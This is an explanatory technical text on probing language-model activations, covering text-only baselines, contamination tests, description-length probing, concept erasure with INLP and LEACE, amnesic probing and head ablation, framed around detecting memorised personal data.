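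The text classifier used as a baseline has to be strong. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the AUROC of a word-count classifier for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 training labels to 0.904 with about 5,000, so a baseline trained on too little data makes the probe look better by comparison. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the best text classifier for detecting unsafe prompts used sequences of 3 to 5 characters instead of whole words. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes with classifiers based on character sequences, word sequences, 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and the average of the input embeddings. It also includes a detector built on a different language model, which can pick up cues that word counts miss.

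A model may represent information even when a probe finds it no more reliably than a method that reads only the text, but the probe's score isn't evidence that it does. For example, searching for the "@" sign would find email addresses in a prompt as reliably as PrivacyScalpel's probe, though the model probably represents them too.

Matched pairs remove wording cues instead of measuring them. To study memorised addresses, an engineer could pair each person whose address the model recites with someone whose address it doesn't, keeping the template, employer and name length the same. The text classifier can then test the matching. If it scores about 50%, the pairs are well matched. If it scores higher, its largest weights show which words predict the label.

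Testing on new templates reveals when a probe relies on cues that all the pairs share. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves whole types of scenario out of the training data and, for comparison, gives a text classifier the scenarios' wording. The comparison is needed because a text classifier may also lose accuracy on new templates, and may lose more than the probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the probe on new test sets. Probes can also fail such tests. In one set of tests in *False Sense of Security* (2025), the accuracy of probes for malicious prompts fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37% after controlling for wording patterns.

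### Excess Separability

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, checked probes with both a randomised-label task and a text classifier, and found that subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's can give badly misleading results. Braun studies benchmark contamination, where a model saw the test questions during training. Detecting this is close to asking whether a model has memorised someone's personal record. Braun trains a probe on the residual stream at every layer to distinguish a suspect set of items from a reference set that the model supposedly never saw.

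A probe will use any difference between the seen and unseen texts, including differences unrelated to memory. Braun cites an earlier activation probe by Liu and colleagues, which had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, where the seen and unseen texts come from different periods. The same method scored 0.540 and 0.519 on a model trained on a known selection of benchmark questions, where dates did not distinguish seen from unseen questions.

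Braun's surface-difference classifier therefore receives four kinds of information about the items:

- the average of their input embeddings
- their character sequences
- simple statistics such as length and the share of digits
- how probable another language model, one that never trained on the items, finds them

Excess separability at layer ℓ is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy:

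Δ_ℓ = BA_ℓ − BA_surface

BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two sets. The randomised-label task repeats the procedure with a random label for each item. Accuracy above chance on this task points to a leak in the procedure, such as an error in how it standardises or splits the data. Because each item gets its own label, the task checks the procedure but, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, does not measure memorising. The probe reads only the question. Contamination makes a model better at answering, so a probe that also read the answer might detect this competence rather than the memory behind it.

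Reporting contamination whenever Δ is large at the best layer can cause false alarms if the surface classifier is weak. In simulations without any contamination, this rule raised a false alarm in 3% of runs when the classifier had 96 features and in 98.8% when it had 1,200. The extra features lowered the classifier's accuracy from 65.2% to 57.0% because it had more weights to fit on the same number of items, and this made the probe look better by comparison. Engineers who add features to a text baseline should check that its accuracy on held-out data goes up.

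Braun's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer:

T = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ (BA_ℓ − BA_ℓ^placebo)

The weights w_ℓ sum to zero, so any baseline that is constant across layers cancels out. The placebo is a second series of probes, trained to separate two halves of the reference set that differ in wording about as much as the real sets do. The model has seen neither half, so the placebo shows how well probes can detect differences in wording at each layer. In simulated runs, adding the placebo reduced the test's false alarm rate from as high as 71.7% to between 3.3% and 8.3%, against a target of 5%.

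Braun then applied the method to two small Pythia models and to a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The larger model's training data included randomly selected questions from PIQA, a reasoning test, repeated either 7 or 50 times.

| Items | Accuracy of the surface classifier | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, split by date | 85.5–85.6% | none accepted | No verdict, because the sets differ too much as text |
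| The Pile, training against validation texts | 49.0–52.1% | 0.94–1.00 | No sign of contamination |
| PIQA, included against withheld questions | 50.8–51.5% | 0.07–0.80 | No reliable sign of contamination |

One of the four PIQA tests at first gave a p-value of 0.0075. This was suspicious because it came from the questions repeated 7 times, while those repeated 50 times gave no significant result. The low value came from the placebo, which depends on a random split of the reference set. Over eight splits, the placebo's contribution to T had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance distribution Braun compared T with. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

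Memorisation may still leave a trace that these tests missed. Braun tested only linear probes on the residual stream, and no attention heads. In simulations, the method detected a difference of one or two accuracy points about 80% of the time, but its power fell from 82.5% to 45% when the variable used to split the reference set was only loosely related to the real difference in wording. The PIQA results suggest that the relationship was also loose on real text.

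The WikiMIA result is the firmest. A classifier without access to the model could tell seen from unseen texts with 85.5% accuracy, so a probe's score on that collection is weak evidence of what the model remembers. A privacy study would risk the same problem if it compared real addresses from the training data with invented ones. It could avoid this by using real addresses randomly withheld from training instead of invented ones.

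### What "encoded" can mean

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the text always contains at least as much information about a label as the activations do. The argument has three premises:

1. Activations R encode a label T to the extent that knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. The measure of this is mutual information, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R), where H is uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no label with equal odds has 1 bit of uncertainty.
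2. The model computes R from the text S and nothing else. Processing can't add information about T, so I(T;R) is at most I(T;S).
3. Different texts produce different activations, so someone could in principle work out the text from the activations. Therefore I(T;R) is also at least I(T;S).

If activations preserve every detail of the text, they contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. This condition is doubtful for a single head, whose 128 numbers may lose details of a long prompt. But no head or layer can contain more information about the label than the text does, because its activations are computed from the text.

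This holds even for memorised facts, although the prompt "The email address of Jane Doe is" doesn't include the address. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could infer, and a reader who already knew everyone's address would need only the name. The model lets someone without that knowledge get the address.

If mutual information can't distinguish a layer's activations from the raw text, then it doesn't measure what people want to know when they ask whether a layer encodes something. Pimentel and colleagues make this point and recommend studying how easy information is to extract, although they don't define a measure of this.

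They also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about which probe to use. A probe's errors can only lower the estimate of mutual information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. This is sound advice for estimating how much information a representation contains, but it is less useful for someone who plans to edit activations along a single direction, because a complex probe may find information that such an edit can't reach.

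Their own experiments show how much ease of extraction matters. They compared BERT, which takes context into account, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. Probes predicted parts of speech better from BERT than from fastText in only five of eleven languages, and BERT's estimated advantage in Basque was −2%. The true advantage can't be negative, because BERT's activations determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The estimate was negative because the probes had to learn from limited data, and the information was harder to learn from BERT's activations. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) later proposed a version of mutual information that takes limited data into account, under which processing can increase the information.

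### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how easily labels can be extracted from activations. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in the shortest possible message. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, then sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is close to 0 bits when p is close to 1, and 1 bit when p is 1/2.

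Bob also needs the probe. In the version called the online code, Alice never sends it. She sends the first block of labels without any compression, and both of them train the same probe on that block. She uses this probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels and blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_B, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{B−1} log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations)

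where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

Take 80 prompts with a yes-or-no label and two heads, A and B. The table shows the probability that each head's probe gives to the correct label, assumed for simplicity to be the same throughout a block:

| Prompts sent | Probe trained on | Head A | Bits | Head B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | nothing | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
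| 11–20 | 10 prompts | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 20 prompts | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 40 prompts | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 12.9 |
| Total | | | 19.2 | | 47.6 |

Without a probe, the message would take 80 bits. The two heads' probes might well reach the same accuracy after training on all 80 prompts, but head A's probe reaches it with far fewer examples, so its message is less than half as long as the other's.

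Voita and Titov applied this method to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, accuracy was misleading because it was higher on the control task (96.3%) than on the real task (93.7%). The code lengths were 302 kilobits for the control task and 173 for the real task, so the control task's random tags were much harder to learn. They repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. A second kind of code, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results.

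Code length also separates trained from random models more clearly than accuracy does. Probes for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the input layer. The code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively.

Code length is not subject to the information-theoretic argument because it depends on how quickly a particular kind of probe learns, which can differ between text and activations even when they contain the same information. A giveaway word in the prompt would also produce a short code, so an engineer should compute the code length for the text classifier as well. A full head map takes a moderate amount of extra compute, since the 11 block boundaries Voita and Titov used mean training about ten small probes per head instead of one. With only a few dozen leaked addresses, though, the early blocks might contain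 no positive examples.

### When the score is low

A probe can score low on information that the model does represent. *Reasoning Theater* used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer partway through its reasoning. At the same layer, the linear probe reached 31.85% and the attention-based probe 87.98%. Someone who had trained only the linear probe could easily have concluded that the layer held almost nothing about the answer. Early probing studies often drew this kind of conclusion from a low score, and Belinkov quotes several that did.

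The two probes differed in which tokens they could use, as well as in whether they were linear. The linear probe had to predict the answer from the activation at a single token, which could be anywhere in the reasoning. The attention-based probe combined the activations of all the tokens so far and learned which ones to weight heavily. According to the paper, the gap arises because the model doesn't represent its answer at every token, so a probe that reads one arbitrary token will usually miss it. A linear probe placed at the right tokens might have done much better.

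Training settings may also have affected the results. The researchers searched for settings that suited the attention-based probe, then used them for both probes. In that search, the attention-based probe scored between 75% and 88% with a learning rate of 0.001, depending on its regularisation, but only 25.5% with a rate of 0.00001, which is about the same as guessing.

There is also some information that no linear probe can detect reliably. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two entries in the activation is positive. The two entries determine the label, yet a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations of signs correctly. Hewitt and Liang found a milder case in real data. On a task about sentence structure, their simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%, although the larger probe also did very well on the control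 task.

Before concluding from a low score that the information is absent, an engineer should try other token positions, several learning rates and a small nonlinear probe with its own control task. It also helps to measure how strong a signal must be for the probe to detect it. Braun's simulations did this by planting signals of known strength and recording how often the method found them. For head outputs, an engineer can add a weak artificial signal to the positive examples and strengthen it until the probe succeeds. If the probe misses even a strong planted signal, its low score on the real label is very weak evidence that the information is absent.

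## Why information a probe can read may go unused by the model

Suppose a head's probe has passed every check so far. It beats the shuffled-label threshold and a text-only classifier, and it works on new people and new templates. The head's output then almost certainly carries information about the label. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that later layers may never use that information. These checks can't show whether they do, because none of them measures the model's output.

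*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one setting, a linear probe on a model's final layer could often identify the right value even when the model had picked the wrong one from about 50 candidates. The probe was right in 73.9% of these cases, about 37 times the rate for guessing.

### Models that encode what their task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether models encode only the properties their task requires. They trained small sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They then probed the encoders for the main verb's tense and for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

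For each property, they also built training data in which it never varied. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help an encoder choose between the three answers if every sentence has the same one. For comparison, they trained the same kind of encoder on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. The probing sentences were new and had a balanced mix of labels, so guessing gives 50%. These are the probe accuracies for an encoder that averages over the words of a sentence:

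| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant | Ordinary data, word vectors learned from scratch | Held constant, word vectors learned from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Removing every reason to encode tense lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points. Much of the information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell sharply without them. But encoders that learned their word vectors from scratch still encoded some information about each property, and about as much when the property was useless as when it was useful.

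In a second experiment, the task was to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller encoders kept less of this information, so encoders may keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

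These were small networks with narrow tasks. A large language model learns to predict all kinds of text, and almost any property of that text can help it do so, so researchers can't run quite the same comparison. The result still applies to particular behaviours. For example, a head's information about a user's gender may help the model choose pronouns but not affect whether it discloses the user's address.

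### Erasing a concept

If a model uses some information, removing it should change what the model does. Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for removing a property, or concept, from activations so that linear probes can no longer read it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept. Call its weights w.
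2. Subtract from every activation its component along w, so that h becomes h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w. Now w·h is zero for every example, and this probe is useless.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations. If it still beats guessing the most common label, remove its direction too, and continue until no probe succeeds.

One round of removal is rarely enough because several directions usually carry part of the information. On a set of word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated words from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before removal and 49.3% after 35 rounds.

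A two-dimensional example shows what the rounds do. In a group of 50 women and 50 men, 40 of the women are nurses and 10 are surgeons, and the numbers are reversed for the men. Each person's activation is (o, g), where o is 1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon, and g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man.

To erase gender, Ravfogel and colleagues train a probe to find the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, which here gives w = (0, 1). Projecting out this direction sets the gender coordinate g to zero. But 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the surgeons are men, so a second probe can still predict gender from the occupation coordinate o with 80% accuracy. Its direction is (1, 0), and projecting that out in a second round moves everyone to (0, 0), which erases occupation along with gender.

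*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) offers a more efficient method, least-squares concept erasure. It relies on the fact that the average activation is the same for every class if and only if no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, which gives every example the same probability. This holds for the usual log loss and any other convex loss.

With a convex loss, a probe's average loss over a class is at least the loss it would have if every example in the class got the class's average score. For a linear probe, that average score is the score of the class's average activation. So if all classes have the same average activation, the probe does no better than it would by giving every example the same score. Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe can lower its loss by putting a little weight on the difference.

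Erasure therefore only has to make the class averages equal, and LEACE does so while moving the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out what correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, this comes to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction measures how far h leans toward one class, and the formula subtracts that much of δ.

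In the example, the average woman is at (0.6, 1) and the average man at (−0.6, −1), so δ = (1.2, 2). The covariance matrix has 1 on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, and the fraction works out to g/2. LEACE therefore turns (o, g) into (o − 0.6g, 0):

| Group | People | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nurses | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Women, surgeons | 10 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Men, nurses | 10 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
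| Men, surgeons | 40 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

Women and men now both average zero, so a fully trained logistic probe gives everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. A probe can still read occupation, because every nurse's value is above zero and every surgeon's is below it.

LEACE's guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. A rule that calls everyone above zero a woman would still be right for 80 of the 100 people. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. A retrained probe that scores 50% on those examples is no evidence that the erasure worked, because LEACE produces this result by construction.

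On real activations, LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an early language model with 768 numbers per activation, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

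### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used erasure to test whether BERT uses a grammatical property when it predicts words. The researchers erased the property from BERT's final activations with INLP, let the model predict words from what remained, and measured how many predictions were still correct. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

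Any large change to the activations may hurt a model, so one control removes as many random directions as the edit did. A second check gives the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrains its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can explain the damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
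| Grammatical role in the sentence | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 83% to 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did not harm the model. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model can leave information unused even when a probe can read it. Grammatical role had the lowest probe accuracy and erasing it did the most damage, but INLP had removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did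 nearly as much damage.

Probes could read coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, so their results would have given little reason to prefer one layer to another. But erasing this information did the most harm at layer 11, where the model's accuracy fell 41 points further than in the random control. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with LEACE, the effect was mild up to layer 8 and again largest at layer 11.

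Later layers may also rebuild information that was erased at an earlier one. After Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech at one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Those layers had rebuilt most of it, presumably from traces that a linear probe can't read or from other words in the sentence. An engineer who checks an erasure only at the edited layer would miss this recovery.

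Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six tests. With INLP, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of them, so those two gave no evidence that the model uses the property. With LEACE, erasing the property did more damage than erasing random directions in all three tests, but the effects were smaller. Erasing fine-grained part of speech lowered word accuracy by 23 points instead of 80. Most of the damage under INLP therefore came from the method rather than from the loss of the property.

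Larger models use part of speech too. When Belrose and colleagues erased it at the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. An older linear method, which also equalises the class averages but preserves less of the other information, raised the loss to 3.24. The apparent importance of a property can therefore differ by more than a factor of two depending on the method used to erase it.

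### When the concept correlates with something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that erasure based on probes can fail even in ideal conditions. Their argument starts by giving the probe every advantage:

1. The concept and the model's main task occupy separate entries of the activation.
2. The concept's own entries are enough to classify every training example correctly.
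3. Among the examples closest to the boundary of an ideal probe, one that reads only the concept's entries, the task's entries also separate the two classes.

They prove from these premises that a probe trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples will put some weight on the task's entries, because tilting the boundary that way moves it further from those examples without reducing accuracy. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if trained for long enough.

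With a small change, the example of the 100 people meets all three premises. Suppose that gender is more pronounced in the activations of the 20 people whose occupation is unusual for their gender, so that female surgeons are at (−1, 3) and male nurses at (1, −3). Probes with w = (0, 1) and w = (1, 1) both classify everyone correctly, but the people nearest the boundary are at a distance of 1 for the first probe and 1.41 for the second. Training favors the second probe, which gives occupation as much weight as gender.

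Projecting out (1, 1) moves the 40 women who are nurses and the 40 men who are surgeons to the same point, (0, 0). A model that predicts occupation from the first entry, and has never used gender, would have been right about all 100 people before the erasure but could not predict the occupation of these 80 afterward. The other 20 end up at (−2, 2) and (2, −2), where their gender is as readable as before. A single round has therefore removed most of the information about occupation and left some about gender.

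A researcher using amnesic probing would conclude from the drop in accuracy that this model relied on gender, and neither of the method's checks would reveal the mistake. Removing random directions would lower accuracy little, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they would rarely line up with occupation. Giving the gender labels back would restore the model's accuracy completely, because among the 80 people at (0, 0) all the women are nurses and all the men are surgeons.

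Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained models. They trained classifiers only on examples that shared one value of the concept, so the concept could not help with prediction, and then erased it with INLP. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever these words correlated with contradiction in the data used for erasure, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%. In a synthetic task, stopping INLP early left the classifier more dependent on the concept than it was before erasure.

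LEACE removes two causes of this failure. It is computed from averages and covariances, so it has no trained boundary that could tilt to gain distance. It also removes only one direction for a concept with two classes, so it can't degrade the activations over repeated rounds. On the altered example, LEACE gives the four groups the same first entries as in the table above. Every nurse's first entry is still above zero and every surgeon's is below it, so the model that reads occupation from that entry is still right about everyone.

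LEACE does not remove the correlation, however. It has to cancel the whole difference between the average woman and the average man, and part of that difference is occupation. In the table, female nurses end at 0.4 and male nurses at 1.6. A model that used only occupation would now score the two differently, and with noisier activations it would start to misclassify female nurses and male surgeons. A drop in accuracy after LEACE therefore does not prove that the model used gender either.

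A probe can also still read gender perfectly when tested only on nurses or only on surgeons. Ravfogel and colleagues had used the example of nurses to warn that this could happen with INLP, and suggested training each round's probe on people from a single profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no linear erasure can equalise women's and men's average scores both overall and within each occupation while keeping a linear signal for occupation. If the averages were equal within each occupation, the overall averages would still differ by the difference between the shares of women and men who are nurses, times the gap in score between nurses and surgeons. In the example, that is (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2. LEACE makes the overall averages equal, so it creates a gap of −1.2 within each occupation, which is the distance from 1.6 to 0.4.

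The medical test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who saw only the erased data did worse at finding tubes than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone.

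He and colleagues propose erasing the differences within each task class instead. In the example, this turns (o, g) into (o, 0.6o), so both entries depend only on occupation. Anyone who knows a person's occupation can still guess their gender with 80% accuracy, but the activation adds nothing to that guess. On the X-rays, this version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE. It also provides a better test of whether the model uses gender, because a model that uses only occupation would behave exactly as before. The method needs labels for both properties, so it only works for correlated properties that the engineer has thought to label.

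### How reliable the interventions are

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured whether interventions of this kind do what they are meant to. Their model was BERT, and the task was to choose "lock" or "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". The interventions targeted the number of the subject, "boy", and were supposed to leave the number of the other noun, "keys", alone. Separate probes, trained on data in which the two properties were independent, checked both. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting and 1 as a perfect score:

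| Method | Target property changed as intended | Other property preserved | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep, which pushes activations to the opposite side of INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, which uses the gradients of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, another linear erasure method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Switching a subject from singular to plural worked much better than erasing its number, even with the same probes. The comparison may be somewhat biased against erasure. An erased activation gets a perfect score only if the checking probe assigns equal probability to singular and plural, but that probe was trained only on activations from real sentences, whose subjects are all one or the other. Canby and colleagues consider this a problem with erasure itself, since no English sentence has a subject without a number.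 The model's later layers also receive an activation unlike any they had in training.

They also answer Kumar and colleagues' criticism of causal tests, which drew on methods that remove a concept rather than switch its value. For personal data, switching means replacing one person's information with another's instead of deleting it. Activation patching is based on the same idea.

No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear interventions did best in layers 1 to 9 of BERT, and the linear switch in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the small Pythia-70M. Its new method had the better combined score on most tests of grammatical agreement, but on one of them FGSM did less damage to the other property.

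Another approach is to compare a probe's weights with the features that affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe on Gemma-2-9B that detects whether a statement is true when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each. The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common, compared with about two expected by chance.

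Removing features that were on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% to 27% of the statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The first result is partly due to selection, since those features were chosen for their influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when features were ranked on half of the statements and tested on the other half.

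Part of the mismatch comes from how Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features for the probe. A feature with a large weight can still matter little if it is rarely active. When they took activity into account, the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most closely aligned with the probe. Engineers should therefore multiply a probe's weights by typical activations before interpreting them.

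Models also differ in how much they use the information a probe can read. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions that encode which broader category a word belongs to. In two Llama models, these directions worked fairly well both for reading the category and for changing predictions. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often readable, but the directions had only a weak effect on predictions. Whether one model uses a concept is therefore a poor guide to whether another does, even when the method is the same.

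### Information that is used though no probe finds it

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a head because its probe scores low. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found cases that could lead to either mistake in one model, a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count black shapes in an image. In an image with one shape, they replaced a square's middle-layer activation with the same square's activation from an image with two. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes could not read the count accurately from such activations. In the final layers, probes on the shapes' activations were over 90% accurate, but swapping those activations had no effect.

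The experiment used a small model and artificial images, and the swaps covered only 20 pairs. The middle-layer activations did not contain an exact count either. When the original image had four shapes, swapping in up to three of these activations never restored the answer 4. The activations seem to contain rough traces that later attention heads combine, and a probe that reads one position at a time scores low on such traces.

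In a language model, the same thing can happen across heads. Let s be 1 if a prompt involves a medical record and −1 if not, and let n be random noise with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose head A writes s + n into the residual stream and head B writes −n in the same direction. A probe on head A is right about 58% of the time and a probe on head B about 50%. Among 1,024 heads tested on 200 validation examples, neither would stand out from the heads that score as well by chance. But the residual stream adds the two outputs, so the noise cancels and later layers receive s exactly.

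Exact cancellation is an extreme case, but many weak contributions can have a similar effect. If probes on 100 heads each reach 55% accuracy and the heads' noise is independent, a probe on the sum of their outputs can reach about 90%. Guo and colleagues found that real heads overlap, so the gain would be smaller. In Li and colleagues' work on truthfulness, a probe on all heads together barely beat the best head, which suggests that little of the truthfulness signal was spread across heads in this way. The same comparison is a quick check for any other label. If a probe on the residual stream or on all heads together scores far above the best single head, a ranking of single heads will miss much of the information.

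A linear probe on all heads would still miss information in nonlinear form. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gendered words to 49.3%, a small neural network trained on the same erased vectors still reached 85.0%. The MLPs in a transformer are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe can't find. For example, no linear probe can detect a label that is positive when exactly one of two entries is positive, but an MLP in the next layer could easily compute it, even if the two entries were in different heads.

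## Testing by intervention whether the selected heads matter

Ranking heads by probe score gives the engineer a list, say the top 48, but no evidence that the model uses the information those heads carry. The most direct test is to replace their outputs while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. This takes no training, so it makes sense to do it before building an edit. If the model still reproduces email addresses as often as before, or if replacing 48 other heads changes its behaviour just as much, there is little reason to edit the selected heads.

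Concept erasure removes only the directions a probe has found, but replacing a head's whole output tests the head even if the probe found the wrong direction.

### Four ways to replace a head's output

Suppose a model completes "The email address of Jane Doe is" with her real address, and the engineer wants to know whether one particular head matters. There are four common replacements for the head's output z:

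| Method | What replaces z | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Does the model need any output from this head? |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many prompts | Does it matter how this prompt differs from the average one? |
| Resampling ablation | The head's output on another prompt, drawn at random | Does the output have to come from this prompt? |
| Activation patching | The head's output on a chosen prompt that differs in one respect | Does that one difference reach the answer through this head? |

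Zero ablation is the simplest method and the most likely to create a state that no real prompt produces. A head's output may include a large part that is constant across prompts and that later layers depend on. Zeroing the head removes this part too, which may cause damage unrelated to Jane Doe. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but an average can also be a value that no prompt produces. Resampling and patching insert real outputs, but combine them with activations from a different prompt.

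Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They take two prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true, and record the activation of a single unit, such as an MLP neuron, on both. If the activation is a on the prompt under test and a′ on its partner, m is their midpoint and v is the replacement, then the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

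A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the unit's difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the unit the value it has on the other prompt. Doses above 1 or below −1 move the unit outside the range that the pair produces naturally.

If a unit has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the paired false statement, replacing the 6 with zero gives a dose of 2(5 − 0)/(4 − 6) = −5. Zero ablation therefore reverses the unit's signal and makes it five times as strong, rather than removing it. On the false statement the dose is +5, so zero ablation strengthens the signal without reversing it. Replacing both activations with a dataset mean of 5 gives a dose of 0, but for another pair, with activations of 5.9 and 5.7, the same mean gives a dose of −8. Mean ablation is therefore close to neutral on average but can overshoot on individual prompts, and the dose from resampling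 depends on which prompt supplies the new value.

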